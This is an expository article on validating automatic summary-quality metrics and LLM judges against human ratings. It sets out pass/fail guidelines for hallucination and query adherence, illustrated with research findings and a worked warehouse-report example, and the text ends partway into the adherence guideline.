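# Validating automatic summary-quality metrics against human ratings

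## Basic concepts: summaries, metrics, ratings and validation

An automatic summary-quality metric gives a machine-written summary a score or a pass/fail verdict without a person having to read it. Validating the metric means asking people to rate a sample of summaries, running the metric on the same sample, and measuring how closely the two sets of results match. Researchers in text generation call this meta-evaluation. It matters more now that many metrics are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because an LLM can misread a document when checking a summary just as it can when writing one.

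### Query-based summaries

A summary condenses a document or set of documents, called its *source*. A query-based summary ("query-focused" in the research literature) does so in response to a particular question or instruction. For example, someone might ask what a 300-page inquiry report found about staffing. A good query-based summary would cover little besides staffing, which a general summary would mention in a line or two. Sources can be very long. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), eight LLMs were given the full text of novels and wrote a summary in response to each of 814 queries.

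Such a summary can fail in two ways. It may contain a *hallucination*, meaning content that the source contradicts or does not support. It may also fail at *query adherence* by missing the question, even if the source supports every sentence. *Faithfulness*, which means support by the source, differs from *factual correctness*, which means truth in the world. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summary that adds a true piece of background missing from the document is accurate but inconsistent with that document. The added background is a hallucination by the definition above, even though it is true.

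The main reason for using an automatic metric is the cost of human evaluation. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, one fact at a time. Checking each biography cost $4, and the biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words, depending on the model. At that rate, checking the 6,500 texts they later scored automatically would have cost $26,000. A developer who changes the prompt or the model every few weeks would have to pay for new checks each time. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) also lists uses for which human checks are hardly feasible, such as filtering training data, picking the best of several candidate summaries, or supplying the reward for training a summariser by reinforcement learning.

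### How the main kinds of metric work

The oldest metrics in common use count shared words. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) compares a summary with one or more *reference summaries*, which are model answers that people wrote for the same source, and gives a score between 0 and 1. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference reads "The council approved the new bridge". The summary "The council rejected the new bridge" has five of the reference's six words and three of its five word pairs, so its recall scores are 0.83 for ROUGE-1 and 0.60 for ROUGE-2. A correct paraphrase, "Councillors gave the crossing their backing", shares only the word "the" and scores 0.17 and 0. Later metrics such as BERTScore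 compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, instead of the words themselves. This helps with paraphrases, but Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that a sentence and its negation may still be scored as similar.

ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary and doesn't use the source or the query. This is awkward for query-based summaries, because each new query needs a new reference. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which describes a system for Slovene, had no reference summaries, which less-resourced languages usually lack. It instead uses metrics that generate questions automatically and compare the answers found in the source with those found in the summary.

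Textual entailment metrics take in the source and the summary and need no reference. At their core is a model that receives two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Laban and colleagues split the source and the summary into sentences and ran the model on every pair. Their worked example has four source sentences and three summary sentences, and the model gave these probabilities of entailment:

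| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Strongest support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler of their two methods takes the highest support score for each summary sentence and averages these scores, which gives 0.67 here. Nothing in the source supports the third sentence; without it, the average would be 0.985. When they gave the entailment model the whole document and the whole summary at once, it returned 0.91, which no longer revealed the error. The user picks a cut-off to get a pass/fail verdict, but averaging makes the cut-off hard to choose. In a ten-sentence summary, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89, so a cut-off that catches one bad sentence in three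 can easily miss one in ten.

A sentence may itself be partly right. Min and colleagues found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and they therefore split each text further, into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. A metric of this kind takes in a text and a body of trusted material. It first lists the claims in the text and then checks each claim against that material. The output is the share of claims that have support:

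score = supported claims ÷ all claims

A text with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, scores 0.75. Min and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia; a summary's claims are checked against its source instead. The formula makes the strong assumptions that whether a claim has support is beyond reasonable dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the trusted material does not contradict itself. It also measures only precision, so a summary with two supported claims and no others scores 1.0 however much it leaves out. A team that wants a pass-or-fail verdict still needs a rule for turning the score into one. For example, if one unsupported claim fails a summary, scores of 0.95 and 0.10 both become "fail".

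An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to rate another model's output. Its input is whatever the developer puts in the prompt. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, say this usually includes an instruction and a criterion, often with a definition, and sometimes worked examples, a reference summary, a request for an explanation, or a required format for the answer. A short program then turns the judge's text output into a score, a pass/fail verdict or a preference between two summaries. Because the prompt can include the query as well as the source, the same method can be used for both hallucination and query adherence. The metric is the combination of model, prompt and scoring rule, so changing any of them makes a different metric. Chehbouni and colleagues note that companies may update or withdraw a proprietary model without notice, which can make a study impossible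 to repeat exactly.

These kinds of metric overlap in practice. For example, a claim-splitting metric often uses one LLM prompt to list a summary's claims and another to check them.

### From ROUGE to LLM judges

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004. According to Oliva and colleagues, its first validation used material from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003 and compared scores for whole summarisation systems, not single summaries. ROUGE remained the standard measure in most summarisation papers for most of the next two decades. By 2020 the systems had improved considerably, so Bhandari, Gour and colleagues collected new human judgements on 25 recent systems to test whether the old validation results still held (*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, 2020). MoverScore, an embedding-based metric that had been among the best on the older data, did worse than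 ROUGE-2 on the new data.

In the same year a second group published a dataset that metric developers went on to reuse. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles and the output of 16 summarisation systems, 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts, who had written papers or a thesis on summarisation, and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four scales:

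- coherence: whether the sentences build into an organised whole
- consistency: whether the source implies every statement
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest

Of the rating scales, only consistency relates to hallucination, and none covers query adherence, because the articles came without queries. The metrics of the time ranked the systems fairly well on consistency and poorly on coherence, but those results come from systems built from 2017 to 2019 and metrics that predate LLM judges.

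LLM judges arrived in 2023. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces them to a study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that capable models could evaluate text at scale but with systematic biases, and to G-Eval, which gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and no reference summary. In March 2023, *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) already treated factual consistency as a yes/no question of whether the summary is consistent with its source.

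Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, ahead of human evaluation at 43%. Only 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge compared it with human ratings. ROUGE is still in use. For example, *Query-Focused Event Summarization* (2026), a benchmark for summaries written in response to a query, reports it alongside BERTScore, an LLM-based score and human evaluation.

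### What validation means

A validation study compares a metric's scores with human ratings of the same summaries. This comparison involves three separate questions, although people often describe the result as one number, "agreement with humans". A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

If two careful people read the same instructions and give opposite verdicts on a third of the summaries, their ratings don't provide a stable standard for judging the metric. Changing the metric will not help, so the usual remedies are clearer instructions and better training for the raters.

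To test whether a metric agrees with the raters, the study needs one final human verdict per summary, called the *reference label*, which comes from combining the raters' votes or settling their disputes. (A reference summary is different, because it is a text.) Good agreement can still mislead. Dai and colleagues cite work on metrics that correlated well with human ratings of consistency, but whose scores did not respond when the experimenters replaced all the people's names in a summary with different names from the source. Ratings on different scales tend to rise and fall together, so a metric that measures one quality can also correlate with ratings of another.

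Raters and a metric can agree closely even when the ratings miss the quality that matters. For example, if raters were told to check only names and numbers, they would probably agree closely with each other, and a metric with the same instructions might match them closely too. They would all pass a summary that gets the names and numbers right but invents the cause of an accident.

The usual terms for this distinction are *reliability* and *validity*. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, whether the same summary gets the same verdict from another rater or on another day. Validity is whether the verdict means what its users take it to mean. Poor reliability undermines validity, but a reliable measurement can still be invalid. In the data of Fabbri and colleagues, for example, crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did in their first round of rating,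 yet the crowd's average scores showed essentially no correlation with the experts'. One summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera" but was otherwise true to its article. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently mistaking clumsy writing for factual error. This suggests that each of the crowd workers' four ratings measured something like overall impression.

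Validity also depends on the setting. Chehbouni and colleagues take from measurement theory the principle that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, not to the test itself. They object that users of LLM judges often treat a judge that did well in one published study as validated for other tasks. They count agreement with human ratings as one piece of evidence for validity, and the consequences of acting on the scores as another.

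### The steps of a study

Dai and colleagues reduce a validation study to four decisions: which texts and summaries to use, which quality to rate, how to collect the human judgements, and how to compare the metric with them. Spelled out as a sequence of work, with the pilot that Chehbouni and colleagues recommend, it goes roughly like this:

1. The team settles who will read the summaries, what those readers will do with them, and which single criterion the study is about.
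2. It writes a *pass/fail guideline*, the rules by which a rater gives one of two verdicts on that criterion, tries the rules on a small batch, and revises them where raters stumble.
3. It recruits and trains the raters.
4. It draws the summaries, with their sources and queries, from the kind of material the metric will face in use.
5. The raters judge the summaries separately, without seeing the metric's verdicts.
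6. The team measures how often the raters agree, then settles the disputes and records a reference label for each summary.
7. It runs the metric on the same summaries, with the model version, prompt and scoring rule fixed beforehand, and compares the verdicts with the labels.
8. It reports the result together with the types of source, query and summarisation system that the sample covered.

In a hypothetical example, a company has a system that answers employees' questions about long internal reports, and it wants an LLM judge to take over checking the answers. The company samples 200 query-summary pairs and attaches the source to each. Two raters independently check all 200 summaries for hallucination. A summary passes if the source supports everything in it and fails if the source contradicts or does not support some part. The judge receives the same source, query, summary and definition,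 and also outputs pass or fail. Nobody rates query adherence in this round, so a summary that ignores the question can still pass.

That makes 600 verdicts, three for each summary. The raters then review the pairs on which they differed and agree on a reference label for each. Comparing the raters' original verdicts shows how consistently they applied the guideline, and comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference labels shows how well the judge can substitute for the raters. Whether two people can apply the rule "the source supports everything in it" in the same way depends on how the company writes the guideline, for example on how it treats rounded figures or reasonable inferences.

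## A pass/fail guideline for hallucination

The instruction "fail the summary if it contains a hallucination" leaves a rater to decide what counts as a hallucination and what to check the summary against. Published studies often report little more than that. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024, 31 of them on summarisation. Five gave no definition of hallucination, and for 11 the survey team could not tell what the raters had checked the text against. Eighteen did not present their guidelines, and only six provided examples. One study gave a text the best score if it had "no stuff that is not factual", which leaves a rater unsure whether to check the source or the web. Some teams may have briefed their raters better than their papers suggest, but readers still can't tell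 what the labels mean.

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that a definition of hallucination state what raters should check the text against, whether a claim fails if that material neither supports nor contradicts it, and which types of error raters should distinguish. A pass/fail study also needs a rule for how much has to be wrong before the whole summary fails.

### Faithfulness or factual correctness

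A summary can contradict its source or add something the source does not support. In an example of contradiction from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an article reported that the fighter José Aldo would defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor, but a summary called it McGregor's eighth defence. Unsupported additions are harder to judge because they may be true. In an example from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that does not appear in the article.

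Maynez and colleagues introduced a similar pair of terms that researchers still use. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Their raters marked both kinds in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, four by automatic systems and one by a journalist. Separate checks, which allowed the use of Wikipedia and Google, showed that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. But 77% of the journalists' summaries also contained hallucinations by the same definition, mostly background that the researchers presumed to be true. They concluded that true additions are acceptable when they improve a summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this.

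Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express the two standards as formulas. Let *a* be an answer containing claims *c*, and let *R* be a reference text. *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* provides sufficient evidence for *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* means that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts *c*. A value of 1 means "hallucination":

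y_faith(a, R) = 1 if at least one claim c in a has R ⊭ c; otherwise 0

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if at least one claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific enough to verify and is false; otherwise 0

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris". The answer "Lyon" gets 1 on both formulas, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is wrong. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for factual correctness. A summary gets the opposite scores, 0 for faithfulness and 1 for factual correctness, if it repeats an error from its source, such as the wrong opening year for a factory.

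To see how much the choice matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small language models, 900 answers in total. One rater labelled all 900 for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the short reference answer was not enough to judge a claim. A second rater independently labelled 300 and agreed with the first on 271. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

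The researchers then gave LLM judges two different prompts. The first defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support, and the second limited it to contradictions and false specific details, as the human guideline did. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the main rater had passed, and its kappa with that rater was 0.02. Under the second, it flagged 40 of them and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed on the same answers (0.69 to 0.71), and one small judge, Llama-3-8B, got worse on two of the three sets of answers. The second prompt was also longer and more structured, but agreement did not detectably improve when the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the first definition in the longer format, so the change of definition explains most of the gain.

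This study measured factual correctness in question answering. The references were short, so most full answers inevitably added something. A summary is based on a whole document, and its reader usually wants to know what that document contains. A true staffing figure from another report would mislead someone who asks what an inquiry found about staffing. The faithfulness formula, with the source in place of *R*, is the right one for that purpose. A judge or rater who applies the factual-correctness formula will pass summaries that should fail. We also can't infer much from the kappa of 0.808 about how well people would agree on whether a 300-page report supports a claim.

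### Borderline cases

Careful readers disagree about what a source supports, even when they agree on faithfulness as the standard. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such disagreements in 1,749 document-statement pairs from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They used LLMs to pick out 344 pairs whose published labels looked doubtful, then inspected those by hand and judged 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled (9.1% and 6.7% of the full set). These are minimum figures, since nobody inspected the other 1,405 pairs. The main sources of ambiguity were incomplete or indirect wording in the document (38%), language with more than one meaning (30%), background knowledge (20%) and numerical precision (10%). After the team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous pairs, MiniCheck, a specialised checking model, fell from second to fifth in the ranking.

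Ding and colleagues gave the ambiguous cases categories of their own. Their dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by several LLMs, including GPT-5. The categories depend on what follows from the document alone and what follows from the document together with knowledge of the world:

| Category | When it applies | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it | 61% |
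| Implicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence, but some part of it has no direct equivalent there | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The sentence follows only from the document and outside knowledge together | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different categories | under 1% |
| Fabricated | The sentence follows from neither, and the document does not contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | about 3% |
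| No-Fact | The sentence contains nothing to check | the rest |

These definitions are tighter than the "benign" and "questionable" labels in FaithBench, an earlier benchmark that supplied VeriGray's documents. Raters also had to cite a web page for each Out-Dependent sentence, so others can check the decision. Under a pass/fail guideline, raters would have to mark each of these sentences as either a pass or a fail.

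One VeriGray article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a "green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary correctly reports that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase because the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers would find the claim unsupported. Out-Dependent sentences like this one make up 9% of summary sentences, which is enough to matter. If they were distributed at random, about 38% of five-sentence summaries, the average length in VeriGray, would contain at least one (1 − 0.91⁵).

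The case for tolerating them is stronger than it was in 2020. In VeriGray, Out-Dependent sentences make up roughly two in five of the sentences that go beyond the document without contradicting it, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. The two studies used different texts and units, so the comparison is rough. Some guidelines allow background. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters first check a claim against the source and may then use credible outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. This gives credit for helpful context, but raters have to agree on what is general knowledge and spend time looking it up. For a company that wants to know what its own reports contain, I would fail background and record it under a separate code. The team can then count how many more summaries would pass under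 the looser rule, without rating anything again.

Maynez and colleagues did not count anything a reader could infer from the document as a hallucination. A stricter rule can fail many answers that human raters consider faithful. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write ten checks for faithfulness and applied them to responses that human raters had already judged. One check, which ruled out any inference or generalisation beyond what the source directly supported, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 answers that the raters had considered faithful, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages usually means combining them, and the raters had accepted that. A workable rule accepts a conclusion that must be true if the source is true, including simple arithmetic, and fails one that is only likely. For example, it should fail the summary sentence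 in *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) that predicts a possible battle over the ownership of a catalogue, where the source has a question about what will happen to the catalogue.

**Paraphrase and rounding.** Different wording is fine if the meaning is the same, but similar wording can hide a change of meaning. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, sales-tax collection "at 40%" became an increase of 40%. Seo and colleagues give a rounding example in which the document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000, in a context where precision does not seem to matter. A guideline can accept correctly rounded quantities and still require an exact match for names, dates and reference numbers. A rounding rule should not excuse an error like that of one summary, which cited Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386.

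Ding and colleagues prompted LLMs to apply their categories, instructing them to accept a summary that was weaker or less certain than its document, but not one that was stronger. Zhang and colleagues found sentences that broke this rule even though human raters had passed them. In one, "the ayes have it" became unanimous support, and in another, a recommendation to approve a housing deal became a settled plan. Ding and colleagues also let a summary state the content of a clearly attributed quotation as fact. That may suit news, but in a summary of an inquiry it could turn a witness's allegation into a finding, so a guideline for inquiry summaries should require the attribution.

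Summaries have to leave things out, so missing context should count as a hallucination only if it makes a remaining claim false or misleading. Zhang and colleagues describe a summary that presented drug-test concentrations as general when the source gave them for two particular laboratory systems. Omitting an important finding is a different fault, and raters should not fail a summary for it under this criterion.

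A few sentences will still have two reasonable readings. For these, the raters in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, chose the label they would defend and wrote "borderline" in the reason.

### One unsupported sentence fails the summary

Most benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. If supported sentences are labeled 1 and unsupported ones 0, the verdict is the minimum of the labels. A summary with labels 1, 1 and 0 has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who give one verdict on a whole summary judge more as if they were averaging the labels, and pass summaries that are mostly right.

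The researchers tested this on four benchmarks with one pass/fail label per text. Because the benchmarks had no sentence labels, five LLM judges of different sizes labelled every sentence. They then measured whether the minimum or the mean of those labels correlated better with the benchmark's verdict. If raters applied the strict rule and a judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match the raters perfectly and the mean would not. A higher correlation for the mean therefore suggests that raters were averaging.

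Another possible explanation is that the judges make mistakes. One wrongly failed sentence changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high a judge's error rate could be before this undermined the test. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and any rate below 50% was acceptable on the other two benchmarks. They labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand and estimated error rates of 10% to 29%, each below its limit. They also checked up to 25 summaries per benchmark that had passed although all five judges had failed at least one sentence.

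| Benchmark | Texts | Judges for which the mean matched better | Passed texts with a sentence that all five judges failed | Those sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two uniform results are weaker evidence than they look. No rater judged the summaries in HaluEval. It treats the original news summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write the hallucinated ones, so an unsupported sentence in a "faithful" summary is a flaw in the original, not evidence of how raters combine their judgments of sentences. AggreFact-Other is mostly answers to questions and other texts that are not summaries, and the reviewer found 54% of the sentences sampled from it too unclear or fragmentary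 to label.

The other two benchmarks do contain human verdicts on summaries, but the results were mixed. For Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall, the correlations on AggreFact-CNN were 0.39 for the minimum and 0.41 for the mean, each with a margin of almost 0.1. For some of the verdicts, raters had marked individual words or sentences, and the benchmarks' creators later converted those marks into a single label. The check on judge errors is also weak. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the confidence intervals for the error rates extend past the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other, although they write that the intervals lie below the limits.

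A small gap doesn't show that raters followed the strict rule, either. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean beat the minimum by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from averaging. The manual review also found errors in summaries that raters had passed. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but according to the source, the team's manager was six games away from the title. The study can't show whether raters missed such errors or noticed and forgave them.

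Either way, it helps to have raters judge each sentence and let a spreadsheet compute the summary's pass/fail verdict. Raters then have to look at every sentence and can't let two good ones make up for a bad one. This takes longer, mainly because raters have to search for evidence. Ding and colleagues used a tool that highlighted the passages most likely to be relevant, which saves time but may steer raters away from a contradiction elsewhere in the document.

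Raters who judge whole sentences can miss errors. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two datasets with human labels for individual sentences, splitting each sentence into about five smaller claims. The mean matched the human labels better in all ten comparisons. They then reviewed 20 sentences that raters had passed but all five judges had flagged as containing at least one unsupported claim, and confirmed an error in nine. Raters should therefore also check each claim within a sentence.

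The strict rule also magnifies raters' mistakes. A rater who wrongly fails 2% of sound sentences will fail about 18% of faultless ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Asgari and colleagues found the same effect with checklists. Their LLM judge passed only 41% of the responses that humans had judged faithful when it applied ten checks together, but 81% when it gave a single free-form verdict. It is therefore worth rechecking every failed sentence, especially when it is the only one in the summary that failed.

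### A worked example

The following guideline would suit the company from the earlier example, which has a system that answers employees' questions about internal reports.

1. Judge each sentence against the source only. Use the query and the rest of the summary to work out what words such as "it" refer to, but do not judge whether the summary answers the query.
2. Find the lines of the source that support each claim in the sentence, and note their numbers. Pass the sentence if every claim has support or if there is nothing to check. Otherwise fail it.
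3. Accept different wording with the same meaning.
4. Accept a conclusion that must be true if the source is true, including arithmetic and conclusions from several passages. Fail a conclusion that is only likely.
5. Accept correctly rounded quantities, unless the exact figure matters, as with a legal limit. Names, dates and reference numbers must match.
6. Accept wording that is weaker than the source. Fail wording that is stronger, such as a possibility presented as a fact, a proposal as a decision, or one person's opinion as a finding.
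7. Fail a claim that depends on facts from outside the source, even if you know it is true. Ordinary vocabulary and common abbreviations are not outside facts.
8. Fail a sentence that leaves out a condition or qualification if a reader would come away with a false belief. Do not fail a summary for leaving out other content.
9. Give each failed sentence a code: C for contradiction, U for unsupported, B for background that may be true, or O for a misleading omission. If you are torn, choose the verdict you would defend and add "borderline".

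The spreadsheet fails the summary if any sentence fails. Now suppose an employee asks how the Leeds warehouse did in March, and the source reads:

1. The Leeds warehouse handled 48,730 orders in March, up from 41,200 in February.
2. The share of orders delivered late fell from 9% to 6%.
3. On 1 March the warehouse began a trial of new handheld scanners on the day shift. It took on 14 temporary staff in the same week.
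4. The operations manager thinks the scanners may have contributed to the fall in late deliveries.
5. Managers will decide in June whether to extend the trial to the night shift.

The system's summary is: "The Leeds warehouse handled nearly 49,000 orders in March, 18% more than in February. New scanners cut the share of late deliveries by a third. A decision on using the scanners at night is due in June."

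| Sentence | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line 1. The total rounds to 49,000 (rule 5), and 48,730 ÷ 41,200 is 1.18 (rule 4). | Pass |
| 2 | Lines 2 and 3 support the fall of a third and the new scanners. Line 4 gives only the manager's opinion that the scanners may have contributed (rule 6). | Fail, U |
| 3 | Line 5, in different words (rule 3). | Pass |

The summary fails, although the source supports five of its six claims. A rater who gave one overall verdict could easily have passed it. If the second sentence were "The operations manager thinks new scanners may have helped to cut the share of late deliveries by a third", the summary would pass. If the first sentence placed the warehouse "in Leeds, West Yorkshire", the summary would fail with code B, because the source does not mention the county.

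A harder version of the second sentence is "The share of late deliveries fell by a third after the warehouse introduced new scanners." Every part has support, but a reader will probably conclude that the scanners caused the fall, and the summary leaves out the 14 temporary staff. One rater might fail it under rule 8, and another might pass it as a plain sequence of events. If that happens in the pilot, the team should decide on a verdict and add the sentence to the guideline as an example.

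## A pass/fail guideline for adherence to the query

A summary that ignores the question can pass every rule in the hallucination guideline, so adherence to the query needs its own rules. The rater checks whether the summary answers the question, covers all its parts, and keeps to any stated limits on length, format or scope. For *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote 100 requests for summaries of BBC news articles. One was for a three-sentence summary of the Brazilian Tourist Board's efforts to attract tourists, so a fourth sentence would break the length limit. Another was for the views of Democrats and Republicans on trusting information from the World Health Organization, so a summary with only one party's views would be incomplete.

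To judge adherence, the rater assumes the summary's statements are true and considers whether they would give the person what they asked for. The hallucination verdict covers whether the source supports those statements.

### Why the two verdicts should be separate

Suppose an employee asks when managers will decide whether to extend the scanner trial at the Leeds warehouse. The source is the same five-line report as before, which puts the decision in June and the start of the day-shift trial on 1 March. Four possible summaries give four combinations of verdicts:

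| | Hallucination: pass | Hallucination: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Adherence: pass** | "Managers will decide in June." | "Managers will decide on 14 May." |
| **Adherence: fail** | "The trial began on 1 March, on the day shift." | "The trial began on 1 May, on the day shift." |

The invented date in May is probably the most harmful of these, because the employee has no reason to keep looking. With a single verdict of "good" or "bad", three of the four summaries would fail, and the developer would not know whether the system invents facts or misses the question. Both faults occur in practice. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a timeline about Ford, it produced one but added the year 2021 to an event that the article dated only to September.

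Checking faithfulness alone also rewards evasive answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that requires models to answer requests using only a provided document. LLM judges decide whether each response addresses the request and whether the document supports it. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest average score for support alone, 85.8%, but fell to second place with 82.9% when responses that did not address the request were counted as failures.

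That filter probably let many poor responses through. Jacovi and colleagues tested the three judges on 450 responses with human labels, and the published error rates are consistent with 150 of those responses failing to address the request. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 94 of the 150, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 111 and GPT-4o missed 121. The benchmark disqualifies a response only if all three judges reject it, so the filter could have caught at most 29. These models date from 2024, but the result is a good reason to validate a judge's adherence verdicts separately from its hallucination verdicts.

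### Hard cases

Some summaries stay on topic without answering the query. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This only restates the question, so it should fail. Raters can check whether the user would have to ask the same question again.

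If a query has several parts, a summary that skips one should fail. One query in the same benchmark was about how robots that clean skyscraper windows work and what they mean for the people who do that job now. It is simpler to fail a summary that covers only how the robots work and give it a code for "partial", just as background has its own code in the hallucination guideline. A team could reasonably pass this summary because it is still useful, but raters would then have to agree on which part of a query matters most. If a query includes words such as "main" or "key", two raters may have different points in mind, so someone on the team should list the required points from the source before anyone rates the summaries.

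Extra material makes an answer harder to judge. In the human evaluation for *Query-Focused Event Summarization*, three postgraduate raters found that over half the content from one system was irrelevant to the query, mostly background and introductory description. Its summaries were generally longer than those from the paper's own system but contained less of the relevant information.

People disagree about how much irrelevant information to tolerate. Liu and colleagues had raters rank five summaries of each article on several qualities, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. When they converted the rankings to pairwise comparisons, alpha was 0.37 for missing information and 0.26 for irrelevant information. The raters' overall rankings followed their rankings for missing information more closely (0.61) than those for irrelevant information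 (0.41), which suggests that omissions bothered them more than padding. A lenient rule that raters can apply by counting seems best, such as failing a summary if more than half its sentences do not help to answer the query. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and the team should adjust it if the pilot produces verdicts that users would reject.

"How did the Leeds warehouse do in March?" could be about the number of orders, punctuality or costs. Benchmark designers can remove such ambiguous queries. For the search questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, for example, three raters checked whether each question had only one correct answer, and the researchers dropped those that failed. A company whose employees ask vague questions can't do this, because its study would cover only the easy part of the system's work. The fairest rule is to pass a summary that answers any reasonable reading of the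 query. Raters should write down the readings they consider reasonable before they see the summary, so that it doesn't influence them.

The last difficulty is a source that does not contain the answer. The Leeds report gives no price for the scanners, so if an employee asks what they cost, "The report does not give the cost" is a complete and correct response and should pass. A summary that describes the trial and never mentions the missing figure should fail. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes a check for whether the answer acknowledges a gap or uncertainty. A summary that invents a price passes for adherence, under the rule that statements are taken as true, and fails for hallucination. Some teams may prefer to fail it on both, but counting it only as a hallucination keeps one meaning for each verdict.

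Systems also say that an answer is missing when the source contains it. In an example from *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 was asked for the purpose of an agreement mentioned in an email. It replied that the email did not specify the purpose, although the email described the agreement as one "to move the equipment" from one company to another. Raters therefore have to search the source whenever a system says the answer is missing. In a 300-page document this can take a long time, and a keyword search may miss an answer that uses different words.

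Exact limits are much easier to check because a program can count words, sentences or bullet points. *MACSum* (2022) measured length this way, without human raters. For vague limits such as "briefly", the team needs to choose a number in advance. Some limits come from the system's standing instructions rather than the user's query, so raters need to see both.

For the company's system, these decisions lead to the following guideline:

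1. Before you open the summary, write down each part of the query, each stated limit and, if the query is ambiguous, each reasonable reading.
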